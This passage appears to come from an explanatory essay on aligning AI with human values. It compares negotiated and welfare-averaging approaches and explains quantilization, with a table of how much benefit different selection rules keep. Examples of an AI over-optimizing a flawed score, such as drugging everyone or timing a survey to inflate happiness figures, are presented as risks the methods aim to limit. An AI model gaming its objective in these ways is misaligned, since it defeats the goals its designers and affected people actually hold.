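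This is right about speed limits, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that someone could defend agreed rules because they produce good results. But people can agree on a limit without agreeing on the reason for it. One resident may want a limit of 20 because of her children and another because of the noise. They don't need a common scale of value, and if the limit turns out badly, they can campaign to change it.

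The two approaches also give different answers in some cases. Suppose a music festival would raise the happiness of 10,000 people by 0.05 points each and lower that of a neighbour with a migraine by 8 points. An AI maximizing the average would hold the festival, because the total gain of 500 points is larger than the loss of 8. A contractualist who compares one person's complaint with another's would side with the neighbour, whose loss is 160 times as large as anyone's gain. Negotiation might lead to a better outcome than either, such as the organizers paying for the neighbour to stay in a hotel. But if no compensation were possible, always siding with the largest complaint would let one person block things that thousands of others wanted.

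People with more power can get better terms, so negotiations need a fair starting point. Babies, animals and future generations can't negotiate at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI could sometimes follow the terms people would have agreed to, which would also avoid lengthy negotiations. The result depends on how designers imagine the bargaining. Rawls expected people behind a veil of ignorance to protect whoever is worst off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximize average welfare.

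If no agreement is possible, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let people run separate AI systems wherever these don't much affect anyone else. For dangerous uses, they hope the parties would at least agree on minimum safety standards. This is a sensible way to avoid needless conflict, but it leaves ordinary politics to settle the hardest cases, where one group's AI harms another group and the two can't agree on terms.

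### Limiting how hard the AI optimizes

All of these approaches leave some score or rule that an AI could push too far. Designers could instead have the AI pursue an imperfect score less hard, for example by setting a target, such as an average happiness of 8, and letting the AI stop there. But many plans might reach 8, including drugging everybody, and the target alone gives the AI no reason to prefer the safer ones.

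In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful method called quantilization. Designers start with a baseline, a range of actions they consider reasonably safe, such as the policies that human officials might propose. The AI ranks these by score and picks one at random from the top tenth, or whatever fraction the designers choose, rather than taking the best one.

If the fraction is one-tenth, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the baseline. If officials would propose something disastrous one time in a million, the AI will do so at most one time in 100,000. The penalty on drift in preference training does not guarantee such a limit.

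The cost depends on the errors in the score. For the policies in the earlier selection model, the table shows the average true benefit of the one that the AI picks:

| How the AI picks | Bell-curve errors, standard deviation 1 | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
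| At random from all of them | 0 | 0 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, picking a policy from the top tenth achieves slightly more than half as much as picking the best of 1,000. If the errors are heavy-tailed, picking from the top tenth achieves more than twice as much as picking the best of 1,000, and about 30 times as much as picking the best of a million. Some optimization is still useful, since picking completely at random achieves nothing.

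Quantilization also depends on the baseline being safe. Suppose one official in fifty would raise the happiness figures by timing the survey to follow the Christmas party, and this trick always puts a proposal in the top tenth. The trick would then appear in 2% of the baseline proposals but 20% of the AI's choices. Selecting from the top tenth can make anything the score wrongly rewards up to ten times as common as it is in the baseline.

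A baseline of familiar actions also makes it hard for the AI to do anything new. If no official would have thought of a cure for dementia, a quantilizer choosing among officials' proposals won't find one either. Designers can widen the baseline to include stranger ideas, but the safety of those ideas is the hardest to judge.

Risks also add up over many decisions. If each decision has a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand decisions is about 1%. Choosing from the top half instead of the top tenth would cut the upper limit on that risk by 80%, but would also give up more of the benefit. The best fraction depends on how large the errors can get, which is hardest to judge for untried actions.
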